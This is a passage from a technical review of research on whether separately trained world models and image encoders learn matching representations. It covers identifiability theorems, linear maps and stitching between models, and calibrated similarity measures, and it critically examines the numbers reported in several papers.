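Zheng and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers each variable up to order and sign. First, LeJEPA must have recovered the variables up to a rotation. Second, each variable must affect a different set of observed values. Third, effects on the same observed value must not cancel when we mix the variables in fixed proportions.

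Cancellation can happen in a very simple world. Let x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. Here x₁ depends on z₁ and x₂ depends on both variables, for a total of three dependencies. If we rotate the variables into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, x₁ depends on both and x₂ only on the first. The total is again three, so we can't use it to identify the original variables. If instead x₂ = z₁ + z₂², the relative effects of z₁ and z₂ on x₂ vary from state to state, and this cancellation disappears.

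In experiments with rendered images over 15 seeds, DSReg separated the variables as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Standard methods that use only the latents, such as principal component analysis, left the variables almost as mixed as before. When the researchers gave two variables identical footprints, DSReg identified the plane they share but could not separate them within it, as the theory predicts. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

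They suggest that variables in the real world may not have identical footprints, but this seems doubtful for raw pixels. A footprint includes every pixel that a variable affects in any state, so a ball's horizontal and vertical positions have the same footprint if the ball can roll anywhere on the table. The cup and the knife could also share a footprint. The practical version of DSReg uses local maps and might still separate such variables, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

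When the conditions hold, two runs also match up to order and sign, so a verifier can transfer rules about single coordinates from one run to the other. Without noise, one paired state would be enough to find the match, as long as no coordinate is zero and no two have the same absolute value.

### Separating what stays the same from what varies

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a more limited goal in *SplitJEPA*. They divide the variables into an invariant block, such as the position of a cube a robot has to push, and a variant block, such as the camera angle and lighting. Their method prevents mixing between the blocks but allows rotation within each.

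Besides the usual pairs of consecutive frames, SplitJEPA needs matched pairs that agree on the invariant variables and differ in the variant ones, such as two images of the same cube in the same place under different lighting. Training requires the invariant part of the latent to be equal for both images. If LeJEPA's theorem holds, this part is A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L, where z_H and z_L are the invariant and variant variables. Two matched images therefore differ in this part by A₁₂Δz_L, where Δz_L is the change in the variant variables. If the pairs together cover every direction of change, this difference is zero for every pair only if A₁₂ is zero. Because the whole matrix A is orthogonal, the variant part of the latent then can't contain invariant variables either.

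Coverage is therefore essential. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some other combination of the two never changes, and training can't separate it from invariant content. Hua and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect agreement. If the average squared difference between matched latents is ε, and the variant variables have a mean squared change of at least μ in every direction, the size of A₁₂ is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, the bound is 0.1. If the variables change less in some direction, so that μ = 0.04, the bound rises to 0.5.

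The proof also assumes Gaussian dynamics and that the sizes of both blocks are known. The researchers report that tests on synthetic systems and robot manipulation tasks support the theory.

A verifier who cares only about the invariant block would have far fewer values to estimate. If 32 of 384 coordinates are invariant, the rotation between two runs' invariant blocks has 496 free values, compared with 73,536 for a rotation of all 384 coordinates. This works only if both developers made their encoders invariant to the same things. If one matched images across lighting and the other across cube colour, the two invariant blocks would contain different variables, and no rotation could translate one into the other.

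## Two JEPA models trained on different views of one scene

Klindt and colleagues tested how well an encoder recovers known variables. In *Social-JEPA*, a preprint from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a map between two trained encoders. They trained JEPA models on different views of the same scenes, with no shared weights or communication during training. They report that a single matrix W, close to a rotation, turns one model's latents into the other's.

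### Toys and streets seen from two sides

Each model is a small vision transformer that summarises an image in 384 numbers. In training, it receives part of an image and predicts the latents of the hidden part, which is about 60% of the picture. It is a world model only in a loose sense, because it doesn't predict what happens next and takes no actions.

The experiments use three sets of images. The first, smallNORB, contains greyscale photographs of toys. One model receives photographs taken from 0 degrees and the other from 160 degrees, and each pair shows the same toy at the same camera height under the same lighting. The second, nuScenes, comes from cameras mounted on cars, and each pair is two frames that different cameras took at the same moment. With the third, ImageNet, both models receive the same photographs, but the second model's training also includes blurring and solarisation,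 which inverts bright pixels.

To find W, Zhang and colleagues rescale every latent coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, put the two models' latents in the columns of X and Y, and use ridge regression:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ penalises large entries in W, which keeps it stable when some directions in X barely vary. W takes up about 0.6 MB, less than 1% of the encoder's size. They compute R² on pairs they did not use for fitting. They also translate the second model's latents back with the inverse of W, then compare distances by rank correlation and count how many of each state's ten nearest neighbours match.

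| Images | R² | Distances | Neighbours shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, 0 and 160 degrees | 0.891 | 0.872 | 73% |
| Car, front and rear cameras | 0.852 | 0.821 | 66% |
| Car, front and side cameras | 0.838 | 0.804 | 64% |
| ImageNet, two sets of alterations | 0.873 | 0.846 | 69% |
| Toys, patches shuffled | 0.720 | 0.540 | 31% |
| Toys, pixels shuffled | 0.616 | 0.280 | 14% |

The score for the front and rear cameras is surprising because their views barely overlap. A lorry ahead of the car is out of the rear camera's view, so no map can recover its position from the rear camera's latent. Any information that carries over between the latents must be about things visible in both directions, such as the weather, the daylight or the type of street. A verifier could perhaps translate a probe for the weather from one model to the other, but not a probe for the lorry's position.

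Zhang and colleagues' data split may also raise this score. They separate fitting pairs from test pairs by timestamp, so of two frames taken moments apart on the same street, one can be used for fitting and the other for testing. Holding out whole drives would be a stricter test.

The toy experiment leaves out the direction a toy is facing, a concept on which two models might well disagree. Each model sees only one horizontal viewing angle, so it never has to represent this direction. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* gives viewing direction as an example of a property whose values form a sphere, and a training target of the wrong shape can distort such a property.

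### What remains after shuffling the pixels

Shuffling an image's pixels destroys every shape but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. From both sides, a white toy under a strong lamp still gives a brighter picture than a black toy under a weak one. A map between two models can therefore do fairly well using brightness alone.

That probably explains why R² is still 0.616 after shuffling. The models must still share something, but it cannot be the shape or position of an object. The R² of 0.891 for intact images should therefore be compared with 0.616 rather than with zero. It leaves about 72% less error than the shuffled control, but this is only a rough guide, because shuffled images also produce different latents.

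Zhang and colleagues write that alignment "collapses" without spatial structure. The word fits neighbour overlap, which falls from 73% to 14%, but not R². The distance and neighbour scores separate intact images from shuffled ones much better than R² does, so a verifier should give them more weight here.

Even at 0.891, the missing 11% of the variance could include all the information about one concept. The smallNORB dataset labels each photograph with its lighting and camera height, so the researchers could have probed for both after translation, but they report no such test.

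### Does JEPA align best?

Zhang and colleagues compare JEPA with other ways of training an image encoder. MAE reconstructs hidden pixels. SimCLR and MoCo v3 train an encoder to produce similar latents for two altered copies of an image. DINO and iBOT train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The table gives R², the rank correlation of distances and the share of common neighbours, in that order.

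| Method | Toys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.891 / 0.872 / 73% | 0.489 / 0.584 / 97% |
| MAE | 0.882 / 0.845 / 69% | 0.409 / 0.450 / 97% |
| SimCLR | 0.678 / 0.641 / 48% | 0.437 / 0.558 / 93% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.987 / 0.994 / 88% | 0.358 / 0.521 / 91% |
| DINO | 0.811 / 0.913 / 95% | 0.283 / 0.391 / 90% |
| iBOT | 0.851 / 0.916 / 87% | 0.283 / 0.391 / 90% |

On the toys, MoCo v3 beats JEPA on all three measures, and DINO and iBOT beat it on two. JEPA comes first only in a shorter comparison with MAE, SimCLR and a plain autoencoder, and its R² there is less than 0.01 higher than MAE's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that good alignment is not unique to JEPA. Their stronger claim is about ImageNet, where JEPA has the highest R² and the best agreement on distances.

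But the ImageNet results contradict each other. JEPA's R² falls from 0.873 in the first table above to 0.489 in the second, while its neighbour overlap rises from 69% to 97%. A smaller test set could explain the higher overlap, because ten neighbours are easier to match among fewer candidates, but it would not explain such a large drop in R². The appendix describes only one ImageNet setup, the one with two sets of alterations, and repeats both scores without explaining the difference.

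DINO and iBOT also have identical ImageNet scores to three decimal places on every measure, including squared error. They are different methods, and their scores on the toys differ, so the most likely explanation is a copying error or one model evaluated twice. The longer ImageNet table in the appendix has the same duplicate scores.

The squared errors don't fit the described procedure either. If every coordinate has variance 1, the average squared error per coordinate should be close to 1 − R². For MoCo v3 on ImageNet, that is 0.64, or about 247 summed over 384 coordinates, but the reported error is 54.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large reported error to differences in the scale of the latents, which the rescaling should have removed. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the ranking of methods is weak evidence that JEPA has a special tendency to align.

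No independent replication or published criticism of the preprint is known as of October 2026. An unrelated model from the MIT Media Lab, also called Social-JEPA, forecasts how text conversations develop.

### Why free coordinates do not imply a linear map

To explain the alignment, Zhang and colleagues first argue that an optimal encoder keeps the information that helps prediction, so two optimal encoders of the same environment should keep the same information. They then note that a perfect model remains perfect when any invertible matrix is applied to its latents, and suggest that separate runs end up with the same information in linearly related coordinates.

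The freedom to choose coordinates also allows nonlinear changes. Suppose a ball rolls towards the middle of a table, halving its distance from it at every step. One encoder stores the ball's position u, measured from the middle, and its predictor divides by 2. Another stores u³, and its predictor divides by 8. Both models predict perfectly with equally simple predictors, but no linear map turns u into u³.

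A linear fit could easily miss the difference. If the ball's positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear map from u to u³ has an R² of 0.84, about the same as the score for the front and side cameras. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the true relation is linear. The researchers could test for nonlinearity by fitting a nonlinear map to the same pairs and checking whether it does better than the linear one on held-out states.

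Ruling out such cases would require a guarantee like the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which does not cover these models. The models have a nonlinear predictor, and they take their prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder instead of controlling the distribution of the latents.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse a case in which both latents come from one shared state u, with z₁ = A₁u and z₂ = A₂u + ε. The best map W is then A₂A₁⁻¹, and the noise ε limits how well it fits. This derivation gives W if the relation is linear, but it assumes the linearity that the argument is meant to establish.

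The freedom to change coordinates also doesn't explain why some methods align better than others. An autoencoder has the same freedom, but its R² on the toys was only 0.611.

### Moving a classifier and training a student

Using W, a developer can convert a linear classifier trained on one model for use on the other without further training. In the preprint's test, the converted classifier was 51.70% accurate, compared with 49.59% for the original classifier applied to the second model without translation.

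Translation therefore raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. How to interpret this depends on the number of classes, which Zhang and colleagues do not give. With two equally common classes, both classifiers would be close to guessing. With many classes, the untranslated classifier would be far better than chance, which would be odd if the two models had arbitrary coordinates. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the second model. Classifiers in their training experiments exceed 85% accuracy, so if the task is the same, the translated classifier is more than 30 points less accurate.

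Inverting W may be part of the problem. Regression shrinks the coordinates it predicts poorly, and the inverse magnifies them again, along with the noise. For a single rescaled coordinate with an R² of 0.489, a second map fitted in the opposite direction would also score 0.489, while the inverse of the first would score −0.05. With an R² of 0.891, the inverse would score 0.88, only slightly lower than a fitted map.

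The second application speeds up training. A new model, the student, trains on its usual JEPA loss plus a penalty for differing from an existing teacher:

‖z_T − W z_S‖²,

where z_T and z_S are the teacher's and student's latents for the same state. The researchers alternate between refitting W and updating the student. The student passed 85% accuracy after 35 epochs, compared with 150 from scratch, at 0.28 times the computing cost. Ordinary distillation, in which a student also learns from a teacher, took 90 epochs and 0.62 times the cost.

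The saving excludes the teacher's training. If the teacher needed as much training as a model trained from scratch, the pair would need 1.28 units of training instead of 2. The saving is useful to a developer who already has a teacher, but it isn't evidence that independent models converge, because the student trains towards the teacher throughout. The method also doesn't give the two models identical axes. W can change at every round, so the penalty allows the student to keep its own coordinates, unlike the direct copying that Yang and Park used on the city maps.

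Zhang and colleagues also trained two models towards each other from the start. These models passed 85% after 55 epochs, compared with 120 for independent ones, but used 12% more computation.

### When the map fails

A map is ill-conditioned if it stretches some directions much more than others. The condition number κ is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, so a rotation has κ = 1. For the toys, κ was 1.68. Randomly mismatching 10% of the pairs raised κ to 14.4 and lowered R² to 0.814. With 30% mismatched, κ was 138 and R² was 0.692. The inverse of W then magnifies an error in the weakest direction 138 times as much as one in the strongest. A verifier would have little warning of this from R² alone, since 0.692 is still higher than the score for shuffled pixels.

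Having too few pairs has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing this with between 50 and 20,000 pairs and show the result only as a plot, but a standard formula gives an idea of the numbers. For Gaussian latents and least squares without a ridge penalty, fitting d coordinates from N pairs multiplies the held-out error by about

1 + d/(N − d − 1).

If the best possible R² is 0.891 and d is 384, then 500 pairs would give an R² of about 0.53, 1,000 would give 0.82 and 5,000 would give 0.88. A ridge penalty would help most when pairs are few. A verifier should therefore plan for thousands of paired states, rather than the 384 that would determine the matrix if there were no noise.

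Differences between the models also reduce the fit. R² was 0.814 between the small transformer and a medium one, and 0.742 between the small one and a large one. However, the caption of the table containing these values still reads "example template", and parts of the surrounding appendix are instructions for running tests, so the values may be placeholders.

The test on different data also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues describe fitting W on one kind of scene, such as daytime driving, and testing it on another, such as night or rain. R² fell from 0.891 to 0.844. But the scores before the change match the toy scores on every measure, not the car-camera scores, and the toy photographs contain no night or rain. A developer who wants to know whether a map fitted on daytime scenes still works at night would have to rerun the test.

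## Planning models built on different visual encoders

The encoders that Zhang and colleagues compared summarise still images and don't involve actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that predict the effects of actions and use the predictions to plan. Each model has a newly trained predictor on top of a different pretrained visual encoder. Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors learn to represent situations similarly, and whether half of one predictor can work with half of another.

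### How DINO-WM plans

All the models follow the design in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which freezes the weights of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, and trains only the predictor. The encoder divides each frame into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and gives each patch a vector of 384 numbers, so a frame's latent has 75,264 numbers.

The predictor is a transformer with six layers and about 19 million parameters. It receives the patch vectors of up to three recent frames, with an encoding of the action attached to each patch, and outputs the patch vectors of a later frame. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted vectors and those the frozen encoder produces for the real frame.

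As in *RoboJEPA*, the system plans by comparing imagined outcomes with a goal image. It draws random action sequences and ranks them by

‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the final predicted latent and the goal's latent. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones and repeats the process. Li and colleagues use 50 sequences per round and 30 rounds. The system carries out the first few actions of the winning sequence, takes a new image and plans again. This replanning hides many prediction errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate from 0.80 to 0.98 in one task, PointMaze, and from 0.74 to 0.96 in another, Wall.

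Two developers who use the same frozen encoder get identical latents for the same frame, so a verifier can use one probe on both models' latents without translation. The hidden states of their predictors, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, can still differ. Li and colleagues compare these hidden states.

### Seven encoders and five tasks

Four of the seven encoders are DINOv2 models, ranging in size from S (small) to G (giant). SigLIP was trained to match images with captions, and MAE was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. These six are transformers, and the seventh, ResNet-18, is a convolutional network.

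In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a maze, and in Wall it has to find the door between two rooms. In PushT, it has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. In the other two tasks, a simulated robot arm gathers about a hundred particles into a shape or arranges a rope. The table gives the success rate for the first three tasks and the Chamfer distance for the last two. Chamfer distance measures how far the rope or particles are from their target shape, so lower is better.

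| Encoder | PointMaze | Wall | PushT | Granular | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| MAE | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.27 |
| SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| DINOv2-S | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.12 |

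These scores come from predictors trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data), whereas Zhou and colleagues trained for 100. Li and colleagues don't report how many attempts each score is based on, but every success rate is a multiple of 0.02, which is consistent with the 50 attempts that Zhou and colleagues used. With 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.74, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

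### Do the predictors become more alike?

Li and colleagues base their study on the Predictive Consistency Assumption, their extension of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to world models. They assume that predictors that learn the dynamics of the same environment should develop hidden states with a similar geometry, even if their encoders supply very different features.

Each predictor has to output the features of its own encoder, DINOv2 or MAE, so the objectives differ slightly and the last layers must map to different feature spaces. Any pressure to converge must come from the scenes and actions the predictors share.

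To measure convergence, Li and colleagues chose the DINOv2-S predictor after ten epochs as a fixed reference, because it planned best overall. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap between this reference and every other predictor after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 epochs, averaged over the layers. The larger DINOv2 models had high overlap from the start. SigLIP and MAE started lower and rose in most tasks, while ResNet stayed low.

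The encoders' features already overlap to some extent before any predictor is trained, which could explain the overlap between predictors, so Li and colleagues also compared the raw encoder features. Overlap between predictors at the first epoch was usually lower than overlap between their encoders, but it often rose by the tenth, especially for the transformer encoders. Each predictor's overlap with its own encoder did not generally rise, so the predictors were not simply returning to their encoders' geometry. In Rope and Granular, overlap with the encoder sometimes fell while overlap between predictors rose.

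This is reasonable evidence that training changes the geometry and that some of the later agreement is new. But a recovery after the first epoch doesn't mean the predictors agree more than their encoders did. A verifier with access to both might still find it easier to match concepts in the encoders.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with the SigLIP and MAE predictors as references. The scores and some of the rankings changed, but ResNet was still the least similar in most tasks. They also continued training to about 50 epochs for four of the encoders. The broad order remained, but overlap rose in some cases and levelled off or fell in others. These results don't show that more training steadily brings the predictors together.

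The size of the overlap is hard to judge without two further comparisons. The first is the overlap between two DINOv2-S predictors trained with different seeds, which would show how much overlap is achievable. The second is a score that excludes neighbours from the same trajectory, which Li and colleagues don't describe doing. Suppose each trajectory has 100 frames and the score uses each frame's ten nearest neighbours. If both models place each frame closest to the five before it and the five after it, the overlap is almost 100%, even if the models arrange the trajectories completely differently relative to one another.

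### Why ResNet stays apart

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, since ResNet is the only convolutional network among the encoders. The original DINO-WM experiments suggest another explanation. ResNet gave the predictor a single vector for the whole image, which can easily lose the position of a small object, while DINOv2 gave it one vector for each patch.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, using only its summary vector for each image. Success fell from 0.96 to 0.58 in Wall and from 0.90 to 0.44 in PushT, although the architecture and training were the same. If Li and colleagues also used a single vector per image from ResNet, the gap may be due to the missing patches. Adding the DINOv2 summary vector to the comparison would test this, as would giving the predictor ResNet's feature map before the network averages over positions.

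Planning is also worst with ResNet in PushT and Wall, so its predictor may have learned less about those environments. In PointMaze, where ResNet does better, two-dimensional plots of its hidden states look somewhat more like those of the transformers.

How well an encoder works can also depend on how the rest of the system uses it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, added world models to robot policies in four ways. Features from the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1 gave the largest gain under unfamiliar conditions in one design, but in another the policy did worse with them than with no world model. Results from one way of connecting ResNet to a predictor are therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

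### Joining two half-predictors

Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together to test whether one could use another's hidden states, which nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't show. They connected the first three layers of one model to the last three of another with a two-layer neural adapter. A second two-layer network converted the output back into visual features. They trained only these two networks and measured how often the stitched model succeeded at planning.

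Li and colleagues chose to cut after layer 3 by testing one pair, with DINOv2 in front and SigLIP behind. In Wall, the success rate was 0.30 with one DINOv2 layer, 0.38 with two and 0.62 with three. In PointMaze, it was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.90. They suggest that the early and middle layers hold a core that transfers between models. A simpler explanation is that the stitched model improves as it keeps more of the DINOv2 model, which has a success rate of 0.90 in Wall by itself.

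The table shows all six combinations with the cut after layer 3. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates and explained below.

| Layers 1–3 | Layers 4–6 | PointMaze | Wall | Wall, retention score | Wall, relative to weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
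| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PointMaze is poor at separating good models from bad ones, since even ResNet scores 0.76 on it. Wall is more informative, and four of the six combinations keep a substantial part of their planning ability there.

Li and colleagues summarise each result with a retention score, which divides the stitched model's success rate by the product of the two original success rates:

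retention = S_stitched / (S_A × S_B).

Because success rates are at most 1, the product of the two is never larger than the lower one, so dividing by the product gives a score at least as high as dividing by the lower rate. With SigLIP in front and DINOv2 behind, success in Wall is 0.64. Dividing by the product, 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.774, gives a retention of 0.83, while dividing by the weaker model's 0.86 gives 0.74. The effect is larger for weak models. If two models each succeeded half the time and their combination a quarter of the time, retention would be a perfect 1.

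With SigLIP in front and MAE behind, retention exceeds 1, although the combination does worse than either model alone. The paper is also inconsistent about MAE's success rate in Wall. The table of planning results gives 0.56, but the text gives 0.66, which would lower the retention from 1.04 to 0.88. For PointMaze, the table gives 0.88 and the text gives 0.90.

### Why MAE fails as the front half

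In Wall, MAE works tolerably as the back half but almost never works as the front half. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in Wall, and say that an adapter can't supply information the front half lacks. But MAE's own last three layers receive only what its first three produce, and the complete model still succeeds at least 56% of the time, so the front half must contain enough information for that. The failure more likely lies in the translation, either because the other model's layers can't use MAE's information or because the adapter was poorly trained.

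The front model may also determine which feature space the planner measures distances in. The planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so the stitched model's output presumably has to be in the front model's feature space. This matters because, as Li and colleagues show in an appendix, a planner can choose badly when its predictions are wrong or when distances between latents do not reflect distances in the task.

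If the linear map between two models' latent spaces stretches some directions more than others, it can change which of two states is closer to the goal. Planning by distance to the goal could then produce different actions in the two models, even if all their predictions were correct and probes recovered position equally well from both.

In the same appendix, MAE's prediction loss is roughly a hundred times lower than DINOv2's, although planning with MAE works less well. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of distorted distances. However, the losses are measured in different feature spaces, so a difference in scale alone could explain the gap in loss.

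### What the adapters could do by themselves

Li and colleagues conclude that good predictors contain exchangeable information about how the environment changes. To support this, they would need to show that the back half contributes something that the two trained networks could not learn by themselves. They could test this by replacing the back half with untrained layers, or by removing it and training only the adapters. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends stitching from a randomly initialised network as a related control, to measure "unwanted learning". Li and colleagues report no such controls, repeated seeds or error margins. They also don't stitch two predictors with the same encoder and different seeds, which would show how much the cut itself reduces performance.

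They also don't say which loss they used to train the adapters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training an adapter on the task with fitting it directly to the receiving model's latents. An adapter trained on the task can more easily solve part of the task itself.

Even a linear adapter can make unrelated models appear compatible. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then joined the colour network to the later layers of the digit network with a linear adapter trained on colour patches. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy. Random vectors in ten noisy clusters also worked, because the adapter only had to map each cluster to a region that the digit network already associated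 with one of its ten classes.

Planning is harder to imitate in this way because the stitched model has to predict continuous changes over several steps. Smith and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the planning results are spurious, but it is a reason to use controls.

The models may also share a non-visual input, proprioception, which consists of the agent's direct readings of its own state. DINO-WM can attach these readings to the patch vectors, and the planning cost in Li and colleagues' appendix includes proprioception. If the PointMaze and Wall models receive such readings, they all get the agent's position in the same form, which could raise both the overlap and the stitched success rates.

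The nonlinear adapter is a further limitation for a verifier, because a linear probe converted with it would generally no longer be linear. Li and colleagues also did not test whether the translation preserves any particular concept, such as the door's position.

### Stitched agents in driving and landing games

A study of game-playing agents has better experimental controls and uses a simpler map. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) divided each trained agent into an encoder and a controller, which chooses actions. They connected one agent's encoder to another's controller through a linear map and a shift. These agents don't predict future states, so they are not world models, but the problem of matching coordinates is the same.

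The researchers got paired states by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game or by recolouring the images. They fitted the map directly to these pairs and did no further training. In CarRacing, agents trained with different seeds on the same green background averaged a score of 175 when connected without a map and 822 with one. Maps between different background colours worked about as well, with scores close to those of intact agents.

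The method did much worse in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. On the white background, the stitched agents scored 19 on average, compared with −413 without a map and 221 for intact agents. Controllers trained under weaker gravity scored below −200 even with a map. Yet in both games, matched states had very similar latents after translation, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.99.

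Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small mismatches are enough to cause a crash. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows an error of about 14% of the latent's length. If this error lies along the direction that represents height, the controller may fire the engine too late.

Coordinates can also move while an agent is still learning. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes R3L, a method that represents each state by its cosine similarities to a set of reference observations. Rotating the latent space leaves these similarities unchanged, so a controller trained on them can work with another encoder. But the latents of the reference observations change at every training step, so R3L uses slowly moving averages of them to give the controller a more stable input. Ricciardi and colleagues could not get R3L to train in LunarLander, so they had no R3L score there to compare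 with their own method's.

Other developers build a shared space before they train the policy. *BIFROST* (2026) trains one encoder on paired data from a source and a target environment, freezes it, and trains a policy on its latents in the source environment. The policy can run in the target environment without further training. This avoids having to map between finished models, but the developer has to collect the pairs in advance, and an encoder trained separately would still have its own coordinates.

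## Large vision and language models: the claim of convergence and its recalibration

The assumption that Li and colleagues tested on planning models extends a broader claim about large pretrained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that the representations of networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and models trained on either are supposed to represent the world that produced both.

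The hypothesis concerns the similarities between inputs, not the coordinates. Huh and colleagues derive it for an idealised model that learns which observations occur together. Up to a constant, the dot product of its latents for observations a and b should be

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

If a and b each make up 5% of observations and occur together in 1% of pairs, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance (0.01/0.0025), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.39. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, the captions would have the same probabilities as the images, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same value for each pair. Two models with the same dot products for all pairs differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a verifier could convert probes between them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and texts contain different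 information, so real models can't match this ideal case exactly.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. The more tasks a model must solve, the fewer representations work for all of them, which is the idea behind Park's city-map experiment. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size.

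Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from giving Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measuring mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16, or 1.6 of every ten neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot. The language models, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend was not measured on current systems. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they used CKA.

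### How unrelated models can score well

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can score higher by chance. The first is width. CKA adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. In a finite sample, even unrelated coordinates have a small covariance. For independent coordinates with variance 1, the expected sum is d_A·d_B/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the numbers of coordinates and n is the number of inputs. This chance contribution therefore grows with the width of either model.

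Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because two unrelated models share an average of k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, whatever their width. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.0098, so Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 was about 16 times the chance level.

The second reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models require more comparisons. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 require 768, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

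A permutation baseline measures both effects. The experimenter shuffles the captions so that they no longer match their images, then recomputes the score. Suppose runs A and B each have one coordinate, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same four states. CKA, here the squared correlation, is 1. Across all 24 orderings of B's values, the average score is 1/3. The original order and its reverse both give 1, so with only four states a perfect score would arise by chance one time in twelve, which is too often to pass the usual 5% test.

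Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a general formula for CKA's average over all shuffles:

√(D_A·D_B) / (n − 1).

D is a model's effective dimension, which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3 if three directions share it equally. In the example, D is 1 for both runs, so the average is 1/3. If D were 3 for both runs, the average would be 3/3, and CKA would be 1 for every order.

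Gröger and colleagues used 500 shuffles for the image and caption data. They set a threshold τ that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below, and report

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

for an observed score s, or zero if s is below τ. If the original result was the maximum over all layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the maximum again, so the baseline includes the search.

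Calibration can remove an apparent trend. Suppose a pair of small models has a similarity score of 0.30 and a pair of large models has a score of 0.50, both on 1,024 inputs. If their effective dimensions are 100 and 400, chance gives average scores of about 0.10 and 0.39. With these averages as thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.18, so the larger models no longer look more alike.

### Which trends survived

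Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and caption test on 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with a ranking of the language models by capability. They used only four of the vision models for Procrustes.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
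| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Under the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. A test with videos and their descriptions gave a similar result for the larger video models.

Calibration removed most of the growth in similarity with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

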